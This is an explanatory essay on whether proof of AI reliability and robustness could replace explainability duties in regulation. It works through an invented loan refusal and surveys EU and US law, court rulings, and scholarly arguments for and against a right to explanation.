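# Whether reliability and robustness requirements can replace explainability in AI regulation

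## What do explainability, reliability and robustness requirements each ask for?

Explainability requirements oblige the maker or user of an AI system to be able to say why it produced a given output. Reliability and robustness requirements oblige them to show, mostly by testing, that the system is right often enough for its purpose and stays right when conditions change. Many AI rules contain both kinds of requirement. Some scholars and regulators now propose that lawmakers ask for proof of performance instead of explanations, because the most accurate models tend to be hard to explain and the explanations that software generates for them are sometimes wrong.

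Take a loan application. Ana asks her bank for a loan. A model puts her chance of repaying at 0.20, the bank requires 0.50, and so the bank refuses her. (Ana and her figures are invented. A real lender would want much better odds than even.)

### How a model arrives at 0.20

A training program, rather than a person at the bank, produced the rule that gives Ana 0.20. The bank's developers started with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a file of past borrowers. For each borrower, the file lists facts, called features (income, debts, missed payments, time in the current job), and whether the borrower repaid. The program runs the formula on each borrower, compares the resulting probability with what happened, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the file, the formula fits the past fairly well. The developers then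 test it on borrowers whose records they had held back, and if it does well there too, the bank uses it for people like Ana.

Sometimes the result is simple enough to read. For example, it might be a scorecard that starts every applicant at 0.50, subtracts 0.20 for a missed payment in the past year, subtracts 0.15 for less than two years in the current job, and adds 0.05 for savings. All three adjustments apply to Ana, so her score is 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Ana and a loan officer can both follow this calculation, and Ana can also work out that with a clean payment record she would have scored 0.40, still too low for a loan.

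Ana's bank uses a model that combines hundreds of features through many thousands of parameters, rather than a scorecard. The effect of a missed payment therefore depends on the applicant's other features. It may count heavily against someone new in a job and hardly at all against someone with savings. The bank can print out every parameter and still not understand how the model reaches its decisions. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls this complexity opacity, and distinguishes it from proprietary opacity, where a firm withholds a model's workings as a trade secret. The two look alike to Ana, but they need different remedies, since an order to show the model to an auditor would end the secrecy without reducing the complexity.

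Banks accept complex models because they are often more accurate. In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a paper for the European think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2025) attributes the accuracy of opaque models to the complicated patterns they can capture. A model that people can understand has to leave out some of those patterns, which typically makes it less accurate.

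### What the bank must explain

Explainability is the degree to which someone can give a person a true and understandable account of why a model gave an output. It depends heavily on who that person is. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from two international standards bodies, ties the term to "a given human audience" that can understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, finds no commonly agreed definition. US bank regulators refer to how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD wants the people affected to understand how an outcome came about, from information that is easy to follow. Ana's bank could meet the US wording, but not the OECD's, with a technical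 file that Ana could not follow.

Then there is "truly". The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification separates a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision whether or not it played any part. A readable statement of either counts as an explanation. Suppose the bank writes to Ana that it refused her over the missed payment. If a missed payment is sufficient grounds for refusal, the letter contains a justification, even if the model would have given her 0.20 without it. The letter is faithful only if the missed payment really did pull her score down. (Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model actually did.)

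A bank can explain a decision in two ways. It can use an interpretable model, such as the scorecard, which is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. Or it can keep the opaque model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. One common type is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to the output; SHAP and LIME are the best known methods. If the average applicant scores 0.60 and Ana's score differs by 0.40, SHAP might attribute 0.25 of the difference to the missed payment and 0.20 to the short time in her job, with her savings offsetting 0.05.

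The other common type is the counterfactual explanation, which states a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a loan that the lender would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Software typically finds such explanations by searching for the smallest change that would get the application approved, which doesn't require inspecting the model's internal workings.

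### What the bank must test

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct outputs in the conditions its makers intend it for. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, also defines it over a period of time, which can be the system's entire lifetime. To measure reliability, the bank's developers check whether about 80 in 100 of last year's borrowers who scored 0.80 repaid. They also count errors by type, because a loan that goes bad and a refusal of someone who would have repaid harm different people. Wrongful refusals are hard to count because the bank never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, raise the same problem about hiring, where an employer mainly sees the performance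 of the people it hired.

Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change, by accident or by attack. A model that did well in boom years may do badly in a recession. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. To test robustness, the developers rerun the model on data from a bad year or from a region where the bank has few customers, change the inputs slightly, and try applications that a fraudster has tuned to pass. If rounding Ana's income to the nearest hundred moved the model's output from 0.20 to 0.55, the model would have a robustness problem however good its average accuracy. NIST extends robustness to unanticipated uses, where the system should at least keep harm to people low, and warns that there can be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

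Resilience is the ability to keep working, fail safely or recover after a fault or an attack. If the feed from the credit bureau breaks and every income field arrives blank, a resilient system stops scoring and passes the applications to loan officers, whereas a system that reads blanks as zero will refuse everybody until somebody notices. The evidence for resilience is a fallback plan and records of drills and past incidents.

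Validation is an activity, while the other three are properties. It is the testing and review meant to show that a system is fit for its intended use. In banks, the people who validate a model should be independent of those who built it. *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) from the OCC, a US bank regulator, names two parts of validation, conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis. Outcomes analysis compares forecasts with results. Conceptual soundness is about whether there is good reason to expect the method to work, which is already some way towards an explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that many supervisors' guidelines on models never mention explainability but imply it through their demands on documentation and validation. The two families of requirement therefore overlap more than their labels suggest.

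Mukundan and colleagues would also have validators check whether the evidence supports the meaning that an institution attaches to an output. Ana's 0.20 is a forecast of recorded repayment. If a bank reads it as a sign that she is careless with money, the bank is making a second claim, which accurate forecasts do not establish.

International guidance for insurance supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, recommends more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders. Ana's bank might divide its paperwork by reader as follows.

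| Reader | Explainability | Reliability, robustness and resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | A plain letter with the reasons for her refusal | Assurance that competent people tested the model |
| Loan officer | The inputs that moved Ana's score, in time to overrule it | Error rates for similar applicants; a warning when an application lies outside the tested range |
| The bank's validator | The model's design, assumptions and limits | Test data, and the means to rerun the tests and add new ones |
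| Supervisor | Documents showing that the bank understands its model | Validation reports, monitoring results, the incident log |
| Court | A reconstruction of Ana's case: inputs, model version, reasons | Records of what the bank knew about the model's errors when it refused her |

### Facts about a system and facts about a decision

It is easy to confuse facts about a system, such as the model being right about nine applicants in ten, with facts about one decision, such as a missed payment lowering Ana's score by 0.25.

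Suppose 1,000 applicants score 0.20 and the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the real frequencies. Then 200 of them would repay. The bank refuses all 1,000 on a sound forecast, and nobody can tell from the model's track record whether Ana is one of the 200. The record would also look almost the same if the missed payment on her file belonged to another customer with the same name. Mukundan and colleagues add that an applicant can resemble past cases on every feature in the data and still differ in circumstances that nobody recorded.

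Huang and Grote also distinguish the requirements by who has to do the work. Experts establish a model's reliability, the public receives an assurance that they have done so, and the developers and the institution bear the burden of proof. But when Ana disputes her refusal, she has to find the error herself.

Explanations can, however, cover a whole system (global explanations) as well as a single output (local explanations). *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita et al., 2025) draws on ethics guidelines from an EU expert group, under which a global explanation includes the design choices and the organisation's reasons for using the system. Where a black box makes it impossible to explain an output, the guidelines call for other measures, such as records of the data and processes behind it and openness to audit. Performance information can also concern a single case. The bank might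 disclose that the model was unusually uncertain about Ana, which Huang and Grote regard as useful for a challenge even though it is not an explanation.

### What people want explanations for

People ask for explanations for different purposes, and evidence that serves one may be useless for another. Six purposes come up often.

1. Finding faults. An explanation can expose the cause of a wrong decision, such as the other customer's missed payment on Ana's file. It can also expose a bad criterion. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024), a blog post, imagines a college whose reasons for rejecting an applicant turn out to include gender or taste in music.
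2. Supporting human oversight. The loan officer has to decide whether to accept the 0.20 or overrule it. According to ISO/IEC, explainability can help users judge how much to rely on a system.
3. Recourse, which is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision in future, taking the past decision as correct. Ana might learn that another year in her job would help. The Cardiff University post rests much of its case on this, because people cannot plan their lives around criteria they do not know.
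4. Contesting a decision. Contestability is the ability of an affected person to challenge a past decision as wrong and have it reversed. Ana would need different information for this than for recourse. Advice has to concern things she can alter, while Huang and Grote note that grounds for a challenge often concern things she cannot, such as race or age.
5. Assigning blame. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to answer for a decision and bear the consequences. If the refusal was unlawful, a court has to work out whether the fault lies with the developer who chose the data, the officer who waved the score through, or the firm that sold the model. NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency.
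6. Showing that an institution uses its power legitimately. For Abiri, legitimacy is the widespread belief among people subject to power that its exercise is rightful, and accurate outcomes still come across as arbitrary when nobody can tell why the system acted. Abiri does not insist on an account of every output. Where that is infeasible, an institution can publish stable principles for the system, send short reason letters when much is at stake, and offer a dependable second look.

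Each job allows the same test, which is whether evidence of reliability could do it as well as an explanation, or better.

### Replacement, priority and complementarity

Debates about explainability run together three claims that need separate evidence.

The replacement claim is that once a bank has proved its model reliable and robust, the law need not demand explanations too. Ana's bank would give its test results to the supervisor and owe Ana no account of the 0.20. The claim could hold for some of the six jobs and fail for others. Schnurr defends a limited version for the EU AI Act's high-risk AI systems, the category that covers listed sensitive uses and regulated products and carries the Act's heaviest duties. Organisations that use such systems must be able to interpret the outputs, and Schnurr holds that information about a system's performance and limits can generally satisfy that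 duty, though particular sectors may turn out to need interpretable models or post hoc explanations. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project; CERRE attributes the views to the author alone.)

The priority claim is that reliability comes first, because even a clear explanation doesn't make a bad model fit for use. NIST takes this view when it presents "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics of a trustworthy system. Someone who accepts the priority claim can think either that a bank with a well-tested model owes Ana nothing more or that it also owes her reasons, so evidence for the claim doesn't settle whether reliability can replace explanation.

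The complementarity claim is that each kind of requirement achieves something the other cannot, so the bank must meet both. NIST leans this way too, since its list of undesirable systems includes accurate but opaque ones and transparent but inaccurate ones. The Cardiff University post goes further, arguing that institutions should not use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions if nobody can explain its decisions.

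## What explanations does the law require today?

EU and US law both entitle Ana to some explanation of why the bank refused her, even if the bank's model is accurate. The US duty, which is older and narrower, requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give specific reasons. The EU has three overlapping laws, on data protection, consumer credit and AI, and Ana has to ask for most of what they entitle her to.

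### The GDPR and the argument over a missing word

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal effects for a person or affect them to a similar degree. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

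Under Article 15(1)(h), people may ask an organisation that processes their data whether it makes such decisions about them, and may obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Neither article contains the word "explanation", but recital 71, part of the preamble, lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards that people should have. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind, so lawyers argued for years about whether a right to explanation existed. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. They thought the omission from the binding text looked intentional, and they read Article 15 as promising only a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is hardly "meaningful" unless it helps people to use their other rights, including the right to contest. *The Right to Explanation*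 (2025), a journal article about the AI Act, still called the existence of a true GDPR right contested and set the question aside.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose readings of EU law bind national courts, first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted. The case was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the lending decisions.

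If the CJEU had accepted that last point, SCHUFA would not have had to tell OQ about the logic behind her score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not have told her because lenders generally don't have that information. The CJEU therefore held that the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. The case then went back to the referring court in Wiesbaden. According to the law firm Michalsons, that court has to decide whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring.

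The judgment also covers reliability. If a country passes a law authorising automated decisions, that law must oblige firms to use appropriate statistical procedures, keep the risk of errors low, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. It must also secure human intervention and the right to challenge the decision. A credit agency relying on such a law therefore needs sound statistics before it may automate decisions, and it must still respect the applicant's individual rights afterwards.

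### Dun & Bradstreet: what counts as an explanation

In February 2025, the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* settled the argument about the missing word. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B claimed the logic was a trade secret, but a federal court ruled against the company in 2019. D&B had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that indicated she was a very good credit risk.

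The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the 2019 ruling, decided that D&B had done enough. CK sued again, and this time the Vienna administrative court asked an expert what an adequate answer would contain. The expert wanted D&B to disclose:

- the personal data it had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value it had assigned to CK on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

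So that CK could check all this, D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU did not go that far, but it held that Article 15(1)(h) contains a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. It derived this right from the right to contest a decision, since people cannot effectively challenge a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The firm must explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this test, and a firm cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

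The Court did not say how to explain a model that its own developers cannot interpret, but it suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation is in slight tension with the requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied", because it can be right about the outcome and reveal very little about the procedure. A complex model may also allow dozens of different counterfactuals for the same refusal. A national court could reasonably accept one as part of an explanation and still ask for more.

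The ruling is firmer on trade secrets. The CJEU rejected Austria's blanket exclusion, which as a rule denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. A firm that claims secrecy must now give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. In Abiri's terms, this is a decent remedy for proprietary opacity but does not reduce complexity opacity.

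### The Uber fine and the proposal to rewrite Article 22

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French authority that worked on the case, traces the fine to a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's systems had temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently removed some of those with low ratings. The Dutch authority treated these as automated decisions because no human took part in them. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the decisions, according to a statement quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*.

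Uber disputes much of this and plans to appeal. It denies ever having automated a permanent deactivation and says 126 drivers in Europe were deactivated over low ratings in 2021, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The fine would be the second largest under the GDPR. It is relevant to the choice between explanation and reliability because the breach of Article 22 lay in the absence of a human, and the article has no exception for fraud detectors that are usually right.

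PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the Dutch authority also opened a consultation in April 2026 on draft guidance about the right to an explanation, including the boundary between general and specific explanations. The authority's survey had just found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention.

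Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, to turn it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. A firm could then rely on contractual necessity even where a human could have made the same decision. The proposal has not become law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described the GDPR amendments in August 2026 as still under negotiation, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German consultancy usd, puts the expected deal in the first half of 2027. Until then, the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings apply to the current text.

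### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, a more specific rule has covered loans like Ana's. Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) applies whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data in assessing a consumer's creditworthiness. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

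Unlike Article 22, the directive applies even when automated processing is only part of the decision. A bank can argue that Article 22 does not cover it because a loan officer signs off on every refusal, but that argument does not exempt it from the directive. The directive covers most consumer credit up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Because it is a directive, Ana has to rely on the national law that implements it in her country.

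### The AI Act

The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) quotes a recital of the Consumer Credit Directive that gives the reason, which is that these systems determine people's access to money and to essential services such as housing and electricity. Under the act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A bank that uses a model it built is both provider and deployer.

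Article 13 sets out the provider's duties to the deployer. The system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret" its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain outputs. Nothing in the article requires an interpretable model or a particular explanation method, which leaves room for Schnurr's view that performance information can generally satisfy it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reads the article much more strictly, though no regulator has reviewed that reading. Under it, a provider that documents its system with SHAP rankings from a single model fails Article 13 if the inputs are correlated, because retraining can then change which feature ranks first.

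Article 14 is for people like the loan officer. The provider must design the system so that those overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, resist the temptation to over-rely on it, and override it. (Article 15 adds requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the act makes both kinds of demand on the same system.)

Only Article 86 gives Ana a right. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank might satisfy that wording by telling her that the score was decisive and that her payment record and short employment were the main elements, without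 explaining how the model combined them. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must also enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also points out that, under Article 86(3), the right exists only where other EU law does not already provide it. After Dun & Bradstreet and the new credit rules, Ana already has most of what Article 86 offers. Article 86 would probably do more for a job applicant whom an employer rejected based on an AI ranking. If a manager really made the final choice, Article 22 would not cover that applicant, and there is no equivalent of the credit directive for hiring.

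### Does Article 86 apply yet?

On its wording, the AI Act applies Article 86 from 2 August 2026, the act's general application date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Omnibus package that became law, postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13, 14 and 15. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, which include credit assessment. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the Commission's text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, and the amended list of exceptions to the general date does not mention that chapter. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), an Austrian government guide that predates the Omnibus, also gives 2 August 2026 for Article 86.

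But the article may currently bind hardly anyone. It covers high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes an Annex III system high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right's practical effect is delayed along with the high-risk rules, until December 2027.

Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. Under the amended text, the act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly on or after that date. Deployers count as operators, and the only exception to this relief for a private bank is the list of banned practices in Article 5. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Every credit model now in use went into service before December 2027. Read literally, the provision prevents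 Ana from using Article 86 against her bank today, and it might still prevent her in 2029 if the bank does not significantly change the design.

A court could disagree. According to the recital that explains it, the relief gives providers time and lets them keep selling an unchanged system without new requirements or certification. Telling a refused applicant what happened does not require anyone to redesign a model, so there is a fair argument that the relief should not apply to Article 86. The regulation doesn't settle the matter, and the service desk publishes the article without a date of application. For now, it would be unwise for Ana to rely on Article 86 when she has two other laws to use.

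| EU rule | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The organisation that decides, or whose score decides | The person affected | No solely automated decision outside the exceptions; safeguards including human intervention and a chance to contest | 2018 |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The same organisation | The person, on request | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied | 2018 |
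| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The consumer, on request | An explanation, a hearing and a review | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | Information for interpreting and using the output | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 14 | The provider, through the design | The people overseeing the system | The means to understand and override it | 2 December 2027 |
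| AI Act Article 86 | The deployer | The person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on its wording; practical reach uncertain |

### The United States

US federal law contains no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but it has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant is entitled to a statement of specific reasons when a lender takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to notify her within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either contain the reasons or tell her that she can have them on request. The statement must give the principal reasons, and the lender cannot merely say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

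The official commentary on the regulation doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. For scoring systems, it accepts two ways of picking the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. SHAP makes something like the second comparison when it starts from the average applicant's score.

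The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, addressed opaque models in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify specific reasons for its refusals. In 2023 it added that a lender does not comply by ticking the closest item on the bureau's sample form if that item is not the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and it is uncertain whether the circulars still represent its policy. Even if they do not, the duty they interpreted comes from the statute and the regulation, neither of which has an exception for complicated models.

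If the bank relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. Ana can then get a free copy and dispute any errors.

Some states have tried to go further. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, would have required a deployer to give anyone it turned down the principal reasons, an account of how and how much the AI system contributed, and a description of the data it used. The person could then have corrected wrong data and, where feasible, appealed to a human. A bank whose regulator imposed equivalent requirements would have counted as compliant. In August 2025 the legislature failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the start from February to June 2026, with further revision expected. The 2024 wording is therefore a poor guide to what Colorado requires today.

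California's privacy agency completed rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses already using such systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A consumer will be able to ask about the system's logic and how it processed her information to produce its output. Lending counts as a significant decision, but the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. They also do little for bank customers like Ana, who still depend mainly on the federal notice, because the state's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already governs.

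### What the bank must tell Ana

In the United States, Ana would get a short notice, probably giving two reasons: a recent missed payment and the length of her employment. The bank could take these from its SHAP figures, 0.25 and 0.20, as long as the figures identify the actual reasons for the refusal. Regulation B does not require the bank to tell her how much each factor counted or what record would have been good enough. If the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name, she would at least know which entry to look for and which agency to write to.

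In the EU she would have to ask for an explanation, but she could expect more. The bank would have to say which of her data it used and explain, in words she can follow, how it reached the refusal. Suppose it reruns the model with a clean payment record and gets 0.42, then adds two more years in her job and gets 0.55. It could then tell her, as the CJEU has suggested, that she would have got the loan with both changes but not with the corrected payment record alone. She could also get a copy of her data, which would show the other customer's missed payment, and have the bank review its decision.

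If a loan officer made the final decision, the applicant's position under the GDPR would depend on whether the officer had any real influence. A bank whose officers follow the score almost every time looks a lot like the lenders in SCHUFA, though part of the Court's reasoning in that case depended on the score coming from an outside agency. Under the credit directive, the applicant would not need to argue about the officer's influence.

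Neither the American notice nor the European explanation has to include the model's error rate for people with scores like Ana's. The directive's reference to the "risks" of automated processing comes closest to requiring it, and a national court might one day interpret "risks" to include the error rate. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the provider to give accuracy figures to the deployer, but it doesn't require anyone to pass them on to Ana.

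## Why do some argue that proof of reliability should take the place of explanations?

Under EU and US law, Ana's bank owes her reasons for its refusal, but it doesn't have to tell her how often its model is wrong. Some scholars think lawmakers have this the wrong way round. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People want explanations so that they can trust AI systems and stay safe from their errors.
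2. Tests can show whether a system deserves trust, even if nobody understands how it works.
3. A duty to explain pushes developers towards less accurate models, or keeps the best models out of use.
4. The law should therefore demand test results instead of explanations.

Few of the writers whom others cite in support accept every step, and several of them want some duty to explain.

### Validation as the main requirement

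Two legal scholars make the most direct case. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, want regulators to treat validation as a central requirement, by which they mean evidence that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They think explanations of complex models too often mislead people. Validation seems more practical to them because it examines outcomes rather than inner workings. They sort AI systems along two axes:

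| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Reliable and readable, such as a linear regression for managing stock. Mostly simple models or low-stakes uses. | Reliable but inscrutable, such as many deep learning systems. Explaining them may cost accuracy, time or money. |
| Not valid | "Pre-valid": readable but not yet properly tested. Fit for supervised trials, not for high-stakes decisions. | Unreliable and inscrutable. The worst case, which regulators may have to ban. |

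If the model at Ana's bank passes its tests, it belongs in the top right. A law that required only explanations would reject it and accept an untested but readable scorecard, even if the scorecard made far more mistakes. A law that required validation would accept the model and reject the scorecard. This protects applicants better against plain error, which is a good argument for putting reliability first.

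The "pre-valid" label in the bottom-left cell is too generous, though, because it suggests that a readable system with poor results only needs more work. If a readable scorecard has failed every test, the bank should throw it away.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would require independent bodies to test systems before and after release, with public datasets so that small firms can afford the tests. They also suggest strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm its system causes even if the developer was not careless. But they warn that validation "must not become a justification for perpetuating opacity", and they would oblige developers to invest in explainability wherever the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. So they accept the priority claim and part of the complementarity claim, but not replacement.

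In their own example, a credit-scoring system penalises certain groups because its data are incomplete or biased, and nobody can find the source of the bias without an explanation. The philosopher Maya Krishnan has argued that detecting discrimination doesn't require an explanation, because statistics on outcomes are enough. Both points can be true. If a bank refuses 40% of women and 25% of men with similar finances, the statistics will reveal the gap but won't by themselves show which inputs produce it.

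### Reasons that have little to do with trust

The argument assumes that people want explanations for trust and safety. Ana may also want one so she can plan her next application or object to this decision, and a reliable model doesn't help her do either.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on this interest. (Her 2022 article, *The Right to Explanation*, has the same title as the later one on the AI Act.) She calls the interest informed self-advocacy, meaning the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. Its three parts are having some say in the rules, being able to adapt one's behaviour to them, and being able to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

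One of her examples is IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Its model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

Even if the model had been right about 95 teachers in 100, the five it misjudged would have had no way to show that it was wrong, and their colleagues would not have known what to do differently the following year.

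Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people explanations only under certain conditions. The interest behind the right is weighty where an institution has power over people and they cannot reasonably avoid it. Lending can qualify, since people who need private property to carry out their plans have a strong interest in credit on fair terms. The right must also protect the interest behind it better than the alternatives do, without imposing too great a burden. Vredenburgh asks for an account of the rules and the reasons for them, rather than a trace of the model's calculations, together with causal explanations at the level of a population, which experts would provide free of charge.

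In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. According to a summary from MINT Research, a group both are affiliated with, they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted.

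Even if these arguments are correct, that doesn't make test results a substitute for explanations. A legislature can create a legal right without a moral right behind it, and the CJEU derived the GDPR's right to an explanation from the right to contest a decision. To replace the right to an explanation with a testing duty, lawmakers would have to show that Ana can contest her refusal just as well without an explanation, or that she no longer needs to contest it.

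### Medicines that work before anyone knows why

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for testing in 2019, with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works was still uncertain when London wrote. Plausible explanations have sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, and many women had needlessly drastic operations before clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

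London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better guide than an explanation. In a passage quoted by Buijsman (2026) in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, London warns that ranking explainability above accuracy in such fields can harm patients "whose diseases go undiagnosed". London also calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" in the same essay.

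The medical analogy is strong, but it supports a narrower rule than "test results instead of explanations". London would approve a system only for the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. London also wants trials that compare the system with current practice and measure what happens to patients, which would provide much more evidence than an accuracy figure from a developer's own data.

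Such a trial is harder in lending, because Ana's bank has no repayment record for the people it refused. It could create one by lending to a random sample of applicants its model would refuse, but it would lose money on many of those loans. Consent also differs, because a patient can decline lithium, while Ana can't decline the score and still have the bank consider her.

*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) answers the "lethal prejudice" charge by pointing out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. A more accurate system can't save lives if doctors don't use it.

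### Trusting a process because of its record

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument from testing a theoretical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a system's result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, medical staff can justifiably trust a chemotherapy dose because the system that calculated it is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow the calculation.

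The evidence of reliability comes from four sources:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
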